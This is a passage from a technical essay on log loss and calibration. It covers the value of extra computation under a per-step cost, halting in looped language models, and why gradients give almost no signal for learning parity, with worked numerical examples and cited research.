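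A second experiment mixes computational and irreducible uncertainty in known amounts. The row has 32 cells, rule 30 runs for only four steps, and the network doesn't see the first h cells of the starting row. Without any computation, its loss would be about 1 bit on each of the 32 cells of the answer. With enough training, the total loss settled at h bits, the uncertainty due to the hidden cells, but the computation the network needed grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it had learned something like trying all 2^h possible values of the hidden cells and discarding those that conflict with the part of the answer already seen. Running the rule forwards requires no such search, so predicting the data took a more complicated program than generating it.

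### When the best predictor in a limited class is calibrated

A predictor that can't multiply may still give calibrated probabilities for each digit, but training isn't guaranteed to make it do so. The theorem that true probabilities minimise expected log loss doesn't provide that guarantee, because the true probability of the correct digit here is 100%, and the predictor can't work out which digit is correct. To guarantee calibration, we need a condition on the class of predictors that training can choose from.

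Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, build on the fact that the right relabelling lowers the loss of any miscalibrated predictor. Suppose a class of predictors is closed under relabelling, so that if it contains f, it also contains every relabelling of f. The best predictor in the class must then be calibrated, because otherwise relabelling it would give another predictor in the class with a lower loss. It may still be far from the truth, but all of its loss beyond the irreducible loss is grouping loss. Decision trees form such a class, because relabelling a tree only changes the numbers at its leaves.

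Logistic regression fails the condition. It forecasts a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(ax+b)) and can adjust only a and b. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half the cases have Y = 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have Y = 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of Y = 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. No curve of this form can match these steps. Log loss is lowest at about a = 1.45 and b = 0. With those values, the model forecasts 67% at x = 0.5, where the true probability is 50%, and 90% at x = 1.5, where it is 100%.

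Its expected loss is about 0.61 bits. Relabelling the forecasts as 0, 50% and 100% would reduce that to 0.50 bits, but the relabelled forecaster is not a logistic regression. The class contains a calibrated forecaster, which has a = 0 and always forecasts 50%, but training does not select it because its expected loss is higher, at 1 bit.

Neural networks come closer to being closed, because a few extra layers can carry out a smooth relabelling, though not every abrupt one. Błasiok and colleagues prove a calibration bound for training on squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If smooth relabelling adds at most one unit, it can lower the error of the best predictor by at most λ, and their measure of miscalibration is at most √λ. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a guarantee for training that penalises the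 squared size of the weights. It is a conjecture that ordinary training of large networks finds these easy improvements. The conjecture fits the poor calibration of some older image classifiers, which had fitted small training sets so closely that improvements on the training data no longer carried over to new images.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the idea on language models in more than 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on school and competition mathematics when they answered immediately. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated.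 The uncertainty was computational, since a mathematics problem has a fixed answer, yet the models' confidence matched how often they were right. The test covers only the most common answer, so the probabilities of the other answers could still be miscalibrated.

When the same base models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could upset calibration. To correct its confidence, a model must adjust its probabilities from the first word, so it must estimate the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, which it can't do without first working through the problem.

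### Bits that no efficient predictor can tell from coin tosses

More computing time would remove the uncertainty about a product digit, but for some questions no feasible amount would be enough. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length) can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

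Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and a predictor forecasts each bit from the ones before it. The seed determines every bit, so the irreducible loss over the whole string is at most 256 bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, discard those that don't fit, and soon predict perfectly. An efficient predictor can hardly do better than forecasting 50% every time, which loses about a million bits in total. As with the A₅ products in the first section, a noticeably lower loss would let anyone beat random guessing by drawing guesses from the forecasts. The 50% forecasts are calibrated, so almost all of the loss is grouping loss.

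Finzi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their measures. For n output bits and polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is within a small margin of n, and the epiplexity is close to a constant. These results describe what happens as seeds get longer, so they don't guarantee that a particular network will fail on a particular 256-bit generator.

Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, build on a theorem of Vadhan and Zheng that covers the cases in between, where an efficient predictor can work out part of the answer. The theorem concerns an answer Y that is short compared with the question X. Among all the random answers that no efficient test can tell from Y, even with X in view, consider the one with the highest entropy given X. The amount by which its entropy exceeds H(Y|X) equals, up to a negligible error, the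 smallest loss above the irreducible loss that an efficient predictor can achieve. Hu and Vadhan show that the best efficient forecast is essentially the distribution of that highest-entropy answer, although computing it may take somewhat more time than the tests it has to pass. For pseudorandom bits, that distribution is 50–50.

All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) recounts that Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed they exist exactly when one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of inputs. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A single pass through a network has far less time than a general polynomial-time algorithm, so weaker assumptions may be enough for a generator to fool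 it. Finzi and colleagues point to cryptographic constructions designed to resist only attackers limited to quadratic time or to shallow circuits.

The hardness also depends on what the question includes. If the 256-bit seed were part of the input, a predictor with time to run the generator could forecast all million bits with no loss.

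## How much log loss does further computation save on one query?

Many calculations are useful even if they stop partway. A forecaster who must give the probability that a twelve-digit number is prime can look at the last digit, then check whether 3 divides the sum of the digits, then run a complete test. About 3.7% of twelve-digit numbers are prime. If every twelve-digit number is equally likely, a forecaster who computes nothing says 3.7% and has an expected log loss of 0.229 bits. Looking at the last digit rules out 60% of the numbers and raises the chance to 9.3% for the rest, so the expected loss falls to 0.179 bits. The check for 3 lowers it to 0.155 bits, and the complete test lowers it to zero.

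### The saving from one step

Let Z_k be everything that the predictor has computed after k steps. It discards nothing, so Z_k+1 contains Z_k. Let Q_k be the true distribution of the outcome Y among all the questions that lead to the same Z_k. A predictor that quotes Q_k is calibrated and makes full use of what it has computed, and its expected loss is H(Y|Z_k). If it takes one more step and quotes Q_k+1, the expected loss is H(Y|Z_k+1). The expected saving is therefore

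H(Y|Z_k) − H(Y|Z_k+1) = I(Y;Z_k+1|Z_k).

The algebra that gave the grouping loss also expresses this saving in terms of forecasts. With Q_k in the place of C and Q_k+1 in the place of Q, it gives

expected saving = E[KL(Q_k+1‖Q_k)].

This is the information gain of the step. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the step never changes the forecast.

When we sum the gains over n steps, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving H(Y|Z_0) − H(Y|Z_n). This total can't exceed the initial grouping loss, no matter how the computation is divided into steps.

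The result depends on the forecaster remembering what it has already computed. If it checked for divisibility by 3 but forgot the last digit, its expected loss would rise from 0.179 to 0.207 bits. A network's expected loss can rise in the same way when it overwrites its intermediate results.

### The value of an experiment

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used this quantity from Shannon's theory to measure the value of an experiment whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. The measure is the expected fall in entropy, which equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the result.

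DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* starts from decisions instead. It defines the expected information in an observation as the average amount by which the observation raises the expected utility of the best decision. If the decision is to state a probability distribution, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this is Lindley's measure.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that choosing an experiment for its expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that the score is logarithmic because Bernardo required it to be proper and to depend only on the probability given to the truth.

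The same identity appears in current work. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) defines the value of an experiment as the improvement in the best achievable score, which is mutual information under the log score. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), which studies how to reward people for informative reports, proves the equivalent result. It also warns that entropy has no unbiased estimator, so the gain is hard to measure from a finite sample.

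A computation works on a question the predictor already has, without bringing in a fact from outside as an experiment does. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of a computation as an internal piece of information. If probabilities are the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian, the predictor gains nothing from this information, because an ideal Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of the question. The derivation above avoids this difficulty because its probabilities are frequencies among questions that look alike after k steps.

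### What typical steps are worth

The gain depends on how uncertain the predictor was and how reliable the new result is. The last column of this table applies when the result is equally reliable whichever answer is true and the predictor combines it correctly with the earlier forecast.

| Forecast before the step | Saving if the step settles the question | Saving if the step is right 90% of the time |
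|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 90/10 | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |
| 99/1 | 0.081 bits | 0.025 bits |

Working out the answer with certainty reduces expected log loss about twelve times as much when the initial forecast is 50/50 as when it is 99/1. A calibrated predictor that is already nearly sure therefore has little to gain from more computation.

The figures in the last column shrink quickly if the predictor handles the result badly. Suppose it starts at 50/50 and reports a result that is right 90% of the time at 99%. Its expected loss is then 0.677 bits, like that of the overconfident forecaster in the coin example, so it saves only 0.323 bits. The missing 0.208 bits are miscalibration loss. For a predictor that was calibrated before the step,

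expected saving = information gain − miscalibration loss after the step.

The right side can be negative. If the predictor starts at 90/10 and replaces its forecast with the new result, stated at 99%, the expected loss rises by 0.208 bits. Stating the result at 90% would leave the expected loss unchanged, because the predictor would only be swapping one 90% forecast for another. To save the 0.211 bits in the table, it must combine the new result with its earlier forecast, moving up to 98.8% when the two agree and down to 50% when they disagree.

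A step that does only slightly better than chance saves very little log loss. Starting from 50/50, a step that is right 51% of the time saves 0.0003 bits and one that is right 60% of the time saves 0.029 bits, so ten times the edge over chance saves about a hundred times as much. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* recounts a related result from Radner and Stiglitz (1984), who found in a seemingly general model that a very small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If the information is useful at all, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range. Whether returns increase also depends on how we measure the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure always gives diminishing returns and another almost never does. The returns in our example increase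 if we measure information in percentage points of accuracy, but they are constant if we measure it in bits of mutual information, because each bit gained lowers log loss by exactly one bit.

### A good step can make one forecast worse

On a single question, the realised saving is

log₂ [Q_k+1(y)/Q_k(y)],

where y is the true answer. Take the step that is right 90% of the time, starting from 50/50. Nine times in ten it saves 0.85 bits. One time in ten it points the wrong way, the probability of the truth falls from 50% to 10%, and the loss goes up by 2.32 bits. The average is the 0.531 bits in the table. A predictor judged on one such case could look worse for having done the work.

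A step can also leave the predictor less certain than it was. When a result lowers a 90% forecast to 50%, the entropy of the forecast rises from 0.469 to 1 bit. DeGroot asks whether someone in this position should regret having made the observation, and answers no. In the cases that give this result, the answer first forecast at 90% is right only half the time, so keeping that forecast would have an expected loss of 1.74 bits. Moving to 50% therefore saves 0.74 bits. In general, the expected saving over cases with a particular result is KL(Q_k+1‖Q_k), which can't be negative, although the saving on an individual outcome can be.

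The more valuable of two steps can also achieve nothing most of the time. In one of DeGroot's examples, an unknown quantity has two possible values. Under one value, an observation is spread evenly between 0 and 3, and under the other, evenly between 1 and 4. An observation below 1 or above 3 shows which value is correct. An observation between 1 and 3, which happens two times in three, reveals nothing. A forecaster who starts at 50/50 therefore saves a third of a bit on average. A forecaster told only whether the observation is above 2 always moves to 67% on one of the two values, and saves 0.08 bits on average. Searching for a counterexample to a mathematical claim can be like seeing the full observation, because it usually finds nothing but occasionally settles the matter.

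### Savings need not diminish

Repeating the same kind of check gives diminishing returns. Other computations give the same saving at every step, or save nothing until the end.

| Computation | Savings at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 (bits) | Total saving if completed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, each right 90% of the time, from 50/50 | 0.531, 0.211, 0.120, 0.060 | approaches 1 bit |
| Halving 16 equally likely candidates | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 bits |
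| Reading 16 random bits to find their parity | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 bit, all at step 16 |

With halving, the expected loss starts at log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Each step removes half of the remaining candidates, which lowers the expected loss by one bit.

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. After the predictor has read 15 of 16 random bits, the last one is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so odd and even are still equally likely. The forecast stays at 50% for 15 steps, and step 16 saves the whole bit. The earlier steps were necessary, but none of them reduced the loss when it happened. (Parity is also hard for training by gradients, for a related reason.)

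Testing a number for primality combines both patterns. Checking the last digit saves 0.05 bits, and checking divisibility by 3 saves about 0.02 more. A complete test saves the remaining 0.16 bits, but perhaps only after a long calculation whose intermediate results hardly change the forecast.

These sequences matter when computation carries a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 bits of log loss per step. A simple rule is to take a step if its own expected saving exceeds the penalty. On the halving problem, this rule correctly takes all four steps. On the parity problem, it stops at once because the first step has an expected saving of zero. Yet reading all 16 bits saves 1 bit of log loss for a total penalty of 0.8, a net gain of 0.2 bits.

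The one-step rule errs only by stopping too soon. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues study choices between actions where the chooser can first run simulations, each with a penalty. They prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the best policy computes too. The best policy may also compute when the rule would stop, because changing one's mind about an action often takes more than one simulation. They also prove that stopping is right if the rule would stop at every point that further computation could lead to. Parity fails this test, since after 15 bits the rule would continue to the last one despite a penalty of 0.05. If every step saves less than the one before, the test always succeeds, which is why *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the rule as optimal under diminishing returns and too quick to stop otherwise. *Metareasoning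 for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) makes the same criticism of its own planners, which evaluate one more cycle of thinking at a time even though any benefit may take many cycles to appear.

Looking only one step ahead is even riskier when the predictor has to pick an action than when it states a probability. Under zero–one loss, a result has value only if it can change the top answer. The 90% check that starts from a 90/10 hedge moves the forecast to either 98.8% or 50%. The favoured answer never falls behind, so the check has no value under zero–one loss, although it saves 0.211 bits of log loss. In an experiment by Hay and colleagues with 25 options, the one-step rule stopped improving early because it soon reached a point where no single further sample could change its choice. A rule that allowed for any number of further samples, but of only one option at a time, did much better.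 Any step that can change a calibrated forecast lowers expected log loss, so fewer steps have no value under log loss, but some still have none, as with parity.

### Paying for each step

In computer science, metareasoning is the problem of choosing which computations to perform. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to the 1960s, when Matheson applied the value of information to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned it into a general theory around 1990. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) states their value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computation. When no available computation has a positive value, the best policy is to stop and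 act.

For a calibrated predictor under log loss, the improvement is the information gain. If each step costs c bits, and N is the number of further steps that a plan takes, the net value of the plan is

I(Y;Z_k+N|Z_k) − c E[N].

Log loss doesn't supply c. Someone has to decide how many bits of loss a unit of computing time is worth.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the penalty for each computation. Similar reasoning applies to log loss. The predictor could stop now with no further penalty, so an optimal plan's expected penalty can't exceed its expected reduction in log loss, which is at most the grouping loss. If each step carries a penalty of 0.05 bits and computation could settle the question, an optimal plan takes at most 20 further steps on average from a 50/50 forecast, and fewer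 than two from a 99/1 forecast.

This limits only the average. In one of their examples, the chooser compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and can simulate the uncertain option, losing a little utility each time. The best policy keeps simulating while the numbers of simulated successes and failures are nearly equal, which by chance can last for any length of time. On rare occasions, it therefore loses more utility to simulation than the decision is worth.

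When many questions share a fixed amount of computing time, the predictor should use it where it reduces loss the most per unit of time. Moving one step from a 99/1 hedge to a 50/50 hedge, with the check that is right 90% of the time, lowers the total loss by 0.531 − 0.025 = 0.506 bits. For a parity problem, the saving should be averaged over the whole run of steps, which gives 1/16, or about 0.063 bits per step. By this measure, the parity problem is a better use of time than the 99/1 hedge, though it would rank last under the one-step rule.

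Choosing the best computation also takes computation, and can take more than it saves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that a good reasoner with perfect metareasoning may do worse than one with none, because both reach the same solution and the second uses less computation. Approximate metareasoning can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, but an Othello program that relied on it still beat a standard search program soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

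Hay and colleagues tested a similar idea on Go, using a small board. Their program stopped simulating a move when an estimated upper limit on the value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. With a nominal budget of 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64% of games against the standard method. It did best with medium budgets. Stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was too small, and the saved simulations helped little later when the budget was very large.

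### Models that choose how long to compute

An ordinary transformer can't move computation from easy tokens to hard ones within a pass. Adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, lets a recurrent network (one that applies the same weights repeatedly) learn when to stop. The method adds a penalty for each step to the training loss, and this penalty corresponds to c. The Universal Transformer of 2019 applied the idea to transformers. Recent looped language models, which developed from it, run each token through the same block of layers several times, so extra loops add computation without adding parameters.

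With adaptive computation time, two tokens in the same text can stop after different numbers of loops. *LT2* (2026) describes the aim as using more computation on positions whose representations are still changing, though the LT2 models use a fixed number of loops in pretraining. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces Ouro, a family of models meant to use few loops on easy inputs and more on hard ones. It's difficult to check whether they do so on ordinary text because, as *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) argues, nobody can directly observe how difficult a token is.

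In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) of Apple measured how much such choices reduce log loss. They trained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters that run at most eight loops. After each loop, a small extra layer called the halting head outputs the probability that a token should stop there. At inference, a token stops once the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold.

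With one common training method, the heads predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops on average, but with a stopping threshold of 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops. This gap is possible because a token with more than 10% of its probability on the last loop always runs to the end. The method also trained the models on a blend of the states from all eight loops, not on the single state available when a token stops. When Wu and colleagues scored each loop's own prediction and added a strong penalty that favoured early stops, tokens stopped after about three loops. These models had a log loss about 0.02 bits per byte of text lower than models without a head that ran the same number of loops.

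To measure how much of this came from putting loops in the right places, Wu and colleagues took the loop counts that the 140-million-parameter model had assigned and shuffled them among the tokens. The total computation stayed the same, but some easy tokens got loops meant for hard ones. The loss rose by 0.008 bits per byte, so the model had learned something about where computation saves the most, but placing loops accordingly reduced the loss only slightly.

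In these runs, a model trained to use eight loops had a loss only about 0.02 bits per byte lower than one trained to use three, or 0.004 bits for each additional loop. The largest model's loss was about 0.24 bits per byte lower than the smallest model's, though the largest model also had much more training data. Averages over ordinary text can hide large savings on a few tokens, since 0.02 bits per byte could in principle come from saving 2 bits on one byte in a hundred. Few passages of ordinary text resemble a question about the middle digit of a product, so the small average is weak evidence about the savings on such questions.

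Part of the saving also disappears when a server generates many texts together, because all the tokens in a batch wait for the one that needs the most loops. With 32 texts, tokens that stopped after about three loops on average waited for 4.4 to 4.7, and most of the advantage over models without a head was gone. For the 370-million-parameter model, stopping early made generation about 1.6 times as fast as running all eight loops, compared with 2.3 times if every token had run the average number. A count of steps per token can therefore understate the work the hardware does.

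*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that halting also affects learning, because the halting mechanism determines which loops get feedback during training and therefore which become useful. In Wu and colleagues' runs with a weak penalty, the mechanism put most of its weight on late loops, so training mainly improved those, and the early loops remained poor places to stop. The measured saving per loop therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as how hard the text is.

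### Capacity is paid for once

A predictor can reduce its log loss by computing further only if its weights contain a procedure for doing so. Storing that procedure uses some of the network's limited capacity (its parameters and layers). The procedure is learned once, in training, and can then be used on every later question of the right kind. How often such questions come up therefore affects whether the procedure is worth storing, but not whether it is worth running on a given question.

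If questions of type i make up a fraction f_i of the training data, and a procedure saves s_i bits on each of them, the average loss falls by f_i s_i. When capacity is scarce, it should go to the procedure with the highest value of

f_i s_i / (capacity used).

At run time, the question has already arrived and its frequency is irrelevant. The figure to compare is

s_i / (computation used).

The two rules can rank the same questions differently. Suppose type A makes up 20% of questions and type B makes up 1%. One procedure saves 0.1 bits on each type A question, and another saves 1 bit on each type B question. Both procedures need the same storage and running time.

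| | Share of questions | Saving on one question | Saving averaged over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 20% | 0.1 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Type B | 1% | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

If a network can store only one of the procedures, it should store the one for A, which lowers the average loss twice as much. If it stores both but has time to run a procedure on only one of two waiting questions, one of each type, it should run the one for B, which lowers the loss ten times as much in the same time. Storing B's procedure would be the better use of limited capacity if type B made up more than 2% of questions, or if its procedure took less than half as much capacity as A's.

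How the network uses its capacity determines which questions further computation can help with. If it stores only the procedure for A, no amount of time will help it with B, and its predictions will stay vague on the questions where an answer would reduce log loss the most. Those predictions may still be perfectly calibrated, and the network's average loss may be the lowest its capacity allows.

A procedure for rare questions saves more on average when many types of question share it. Multiplication, for example, is useful for invoices, physics exercises and scaling up recipes. If 50 types of question each make up 0.1% of the data, and one procedure saves one bit on each question, its average saving is 0.05 bits, more than that of either A or B. The saving from any one of these types alone would be 0.001 bits, less than that of either A or B. A general method can therefore be worth its capacity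 when a separate trick for each type would not be.

Using a stored procedure on a question adds no computation in an ordinary transformer, because every token goes through all the layers anyway. The only constraint is capacity, including the number of steps that fit into the available layers. Looped models and written reasoning can run for longer on harder questions, so each extra step adds computation.

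### When it is best to stay vague

If extra computation and capacity carried no penalty, a predictor trained to minimise log loss should keep computing as long as any sequence of steps could change its forecast. It should remain uncertain only when the uncertainty is irreducible or when no computation available to it would help, as with pseudorandom bits whose seed is hidden.

If each step of computation carries a penalty of c bits, the predictor should keep its vague forecast when no plan for further computation has an expected reduction in log loss greater than c times its expected number of steps. Checking only the next step isn't enough, because a longer plan may still be worthwhile. For the parity of 16 bits, the break-even penalty is 0.0625 bits a step. At 0.05 the predictor should read all 16 bits, and at 0.07 it should read none and say 50%. It should never read just eight, because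 it would incur the penalty for eight steps and still have to say 50%.

A network with limited capacity does best to stay vague on a type of question when any procedure for answering it would displace something that lowers the average loss more. This is the case for type B, even though answering one of its questions would save a full bit. On the same questions, a network large enough to store both procedures lowers its average loss by a further 0.01 bits by learning to answer type B.

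## When does a possible saving produce a training gradient?

A network with room for a useful procedure may not learn it. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that each lower the loss on a batch of examples. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. A much lower loss at some distant setting of the weights affects these steps only if the loss slopes down towards that setting from the current one.

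In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show that a lower loss can exist with almost no slope leading to it. They study tree tensor networks, simple models that combine their inputs step by step up a tree and that can compute parity. They prove that if some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly, then from any other setting there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They also study a setting where the network gives odd and even 50% each for every input of n bits. Within a small distance δ of this setting, the loss can fall by at most a constant times δ^(n/2+1). With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so halving the distance cuts this limit by a factor of about 131,000, and the downhill path is almost level at the start. The limit is for squared error and for this one setting, and training that starts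 elsewhere may find a steeper slope.

### Forecast minus outcome

For a yes-or-no question, a network usually computes a logit t, which can be any real number, and turns it into a forecast p = 1/(1 + e^−t). With the outcome y coded as 0 or 1, the log loss in nats is

ln(1 + e^t) − yt.

The first term has slope p and the second has slope −y, so

slope of the loss in t = p − y.

The slope of the log loss with respect to the logit is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the negative of the residual. If the forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, the slope is −0.7, so raising the logit lowers the loss. If the event doesn't happen, the slope is 0.3, so lowering the logit lowers the loss. With more than two possible outcomes, each has its own logit, and the same formula holds for each.

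When a calibrated predictor forecasts 30%, the event happens in 30% of cases, so the average slope over those cases is 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The slopes cancel in the same way in every group of equal forecasts. A small change that depends only on the forecast moves all the logits in a group by the same amount, so its gradient is zero. But individual cases still have nonzero slopes, so a change that moves logits in the same group by different amounts can have a nonzero gradient.

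Suppose a weight w, starting at zero, adds w f(x) to the logit, where f is some feature of the input. The slope in w is the average of (p − y) f(x). Writing q(x) for the true probability of the event given the input, this is

gradient along f = E[(p − q(x)) f(x)].

For a calibrated predictor, the gradient is nonzero only if f differs between cases to which the predictor assigns the same probability, and the true probabilities of those cases differ. The vague forecaster in the coin example says 50% when the true probability is 90% after heads and 10% after tails. The gradient is −0.4 if f is +1 after heads and −1 after tails, but zero if f records the toss of an unrelated coin.

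The formula also covers weights deep inside a network. For such a weight, f(x) is the rate at which the logit for input x changes as the weight changes. A training gradient requires that changing some weight moves the logits for heads and tails apart, but it doesn't require a finished feature for the coin.

### How steep can the slope be?

The grouping loss limits the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

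|E[(p − q)f]| ≤ √E[f²] × √E[(p − q)²].

Pinsker's inequality states that for a binary outcome, KL(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)² nats. For a calibrated predictor, the average of this KL divergence is the grouping loss. Calling it D, in nats, we get

|gradient along f| ≤ √E[f²] × √(D/2).

In the coin example, D is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, and E[f²] is 1. The bound is therefore 0.43, and the gradient's size is 0.40.

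The next table keeps the 50% forecast but brings the true probabilities closer to it.

| True probabilities | Possible saving | Size of gradient | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.029 bits | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.0003 bits | 0.01 | 0.01 |

From the first row to the last, the saving shrinks by a factor of about 1,800 and the gradient by a factor of 40. If the true probabilities are 50% plus and minus a small ε, the saving is about 2ε² nats and the gradient is ε, so the gradient shrinks only as the square root of the saving. A gradient can therefore be large enough to move the weights even when the resulting saving would be too small to see on a loss curve.

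Conversely, if the gradient along f has size g, changing w alone can save at least 2g²/E[f²] nats, because the slope of the loss in t never changes faster than 1/4 per unit of t. In the coin example, the guaranteed saving is 0.32 of the 0.368 nats. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives the version for squared error. If a feature has values between −1 and 1 and its product with the residual averages β, adding β times the feature to the forecast lowers the squared error by at least β². For the coin, β is 0.4 and the squared error falls by exactly 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09.

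The paper uses this to show that minimising the loss over networks of a suitable size leaves little correlation between the residual and any feature that a somewhat smaller network could compute. It assumes that training gets close to the lowest loss those networks can achieve, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. A large saving may be available even when every feature within reach has a gradient near zero.

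### Rare queries

Suppose the feature is nonzero on only a fraction r of queries, and those queries behave like the coin example. Then the average saving is 0.531r bits and the average gradient has size 0.4r.

Training estimates this gradient from a sample. On a relevant query, the slope is −0.5 nine times in ten and +0.5 the other time. The average over n examples has a standard deviation of √[(0.25r − 0.16r²)/n]. For small r, this equals the signal of 0.4r when

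n ≈ 0.25/(0.16r) ≈ 1.6/r.

If one query in a million is relevant, the signal matches the noise after about 1.6 million examples. A signal three times the noise requires nine times as many examples. Using many small batches instead of one large one makes little difference, provided the weights hardly change between batches. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally.

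Weaker features take longer. With true probabilities of 51% and 49%, the signal matches the noise after about 2,500/r examples. By then the possible savings total 0.72 bits, compared with 0.83 bits in the coin example. So, as a rough rule, the signal from a feature that captures the whole saving matches the noise once the missed savings total a little under one bit. Halving how often a type of query comes up delays learning about as much as halving the saving on each query.

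This calculation assumes that the feature is zero on every irrelevant query, which makes learning easier. In a network, the same weight usually affects many kinds of query. Suppose that changing it also pushes the logits on all the other queries up or down at random, and that the forecasts there are also 50%. These pushes have no benefit on average but add noise, which raises the number of examples needed to about 1.6/r². For a type that makes up one query in a thousand, that is 1.6 million examples instead of 1,600. A network that already distinguishes the relevant queries from the rest can therefore learn a procedure for them from far fewer examples.

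### Why parity offers a large saving and almost no slope

As the previous section showed, computing the parity of random bits doesn't reduce the loss until the last bit is included. A related obstacle arises in training when the model has to learn which bits matter. Suppose the input is d random bits, and the outcome is whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. A forecast of 50% is calibrated and has a grouping loss of one bit.

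If the network already had a feature equal to the right parity, the gradient along it would have size 0.5, with no noise. But on random inputs, the parities of two different subsets agree exactly half the time, so a feature that computes the wrong parity has a gradient of zero. Other features do little better on average, because for any feature with a mean square of 1, the squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to 1, so they average 2^−d. With 30 bits, a typical correlation is about 1 in 33,000. The gradient is half of that, and the sampling noise falls to the same size only after about 2^30, or a billion, examples.

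Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove a general form of this. When the target parity is chosen at random, the variance of the exact gradient across choices is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The bound holds for any architecture and covers log loss. They also trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every parity. Learning became harder as d increased, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. They stress that the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset. If the subset is fixed and known in advance, one can choose an architecture that learns the parity.

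*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this theorem doesn't prove that training must fail. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, even though their average reveals almost nothing. Proving that training must fail requires a further assumption, such as small errors in the gradients. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis of gradient variance to sets of target functions that are only almost pairwise independent, so the argument doesn't require exact parity.

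In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks k small images, each containing a sloping line, and trained them to tell whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Training on the final answer alone worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the loss also included the network's error on each image, training succeeded within 2,500 steps at every k they tested. With three or more images, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients at the start of training was extremely small when the loss used only the final answer.

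Grading the column totals helped with multiplication in the same way. Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that gradient methods with limited precision need many steps to learn parity from final answers alone. A one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct earlier results at each step. Training on final answers can thus lead to the same procedure as training on intermediate results, but only the intermediate results give a usable gradient from the start.

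### Progress that the loss doesn't reveal

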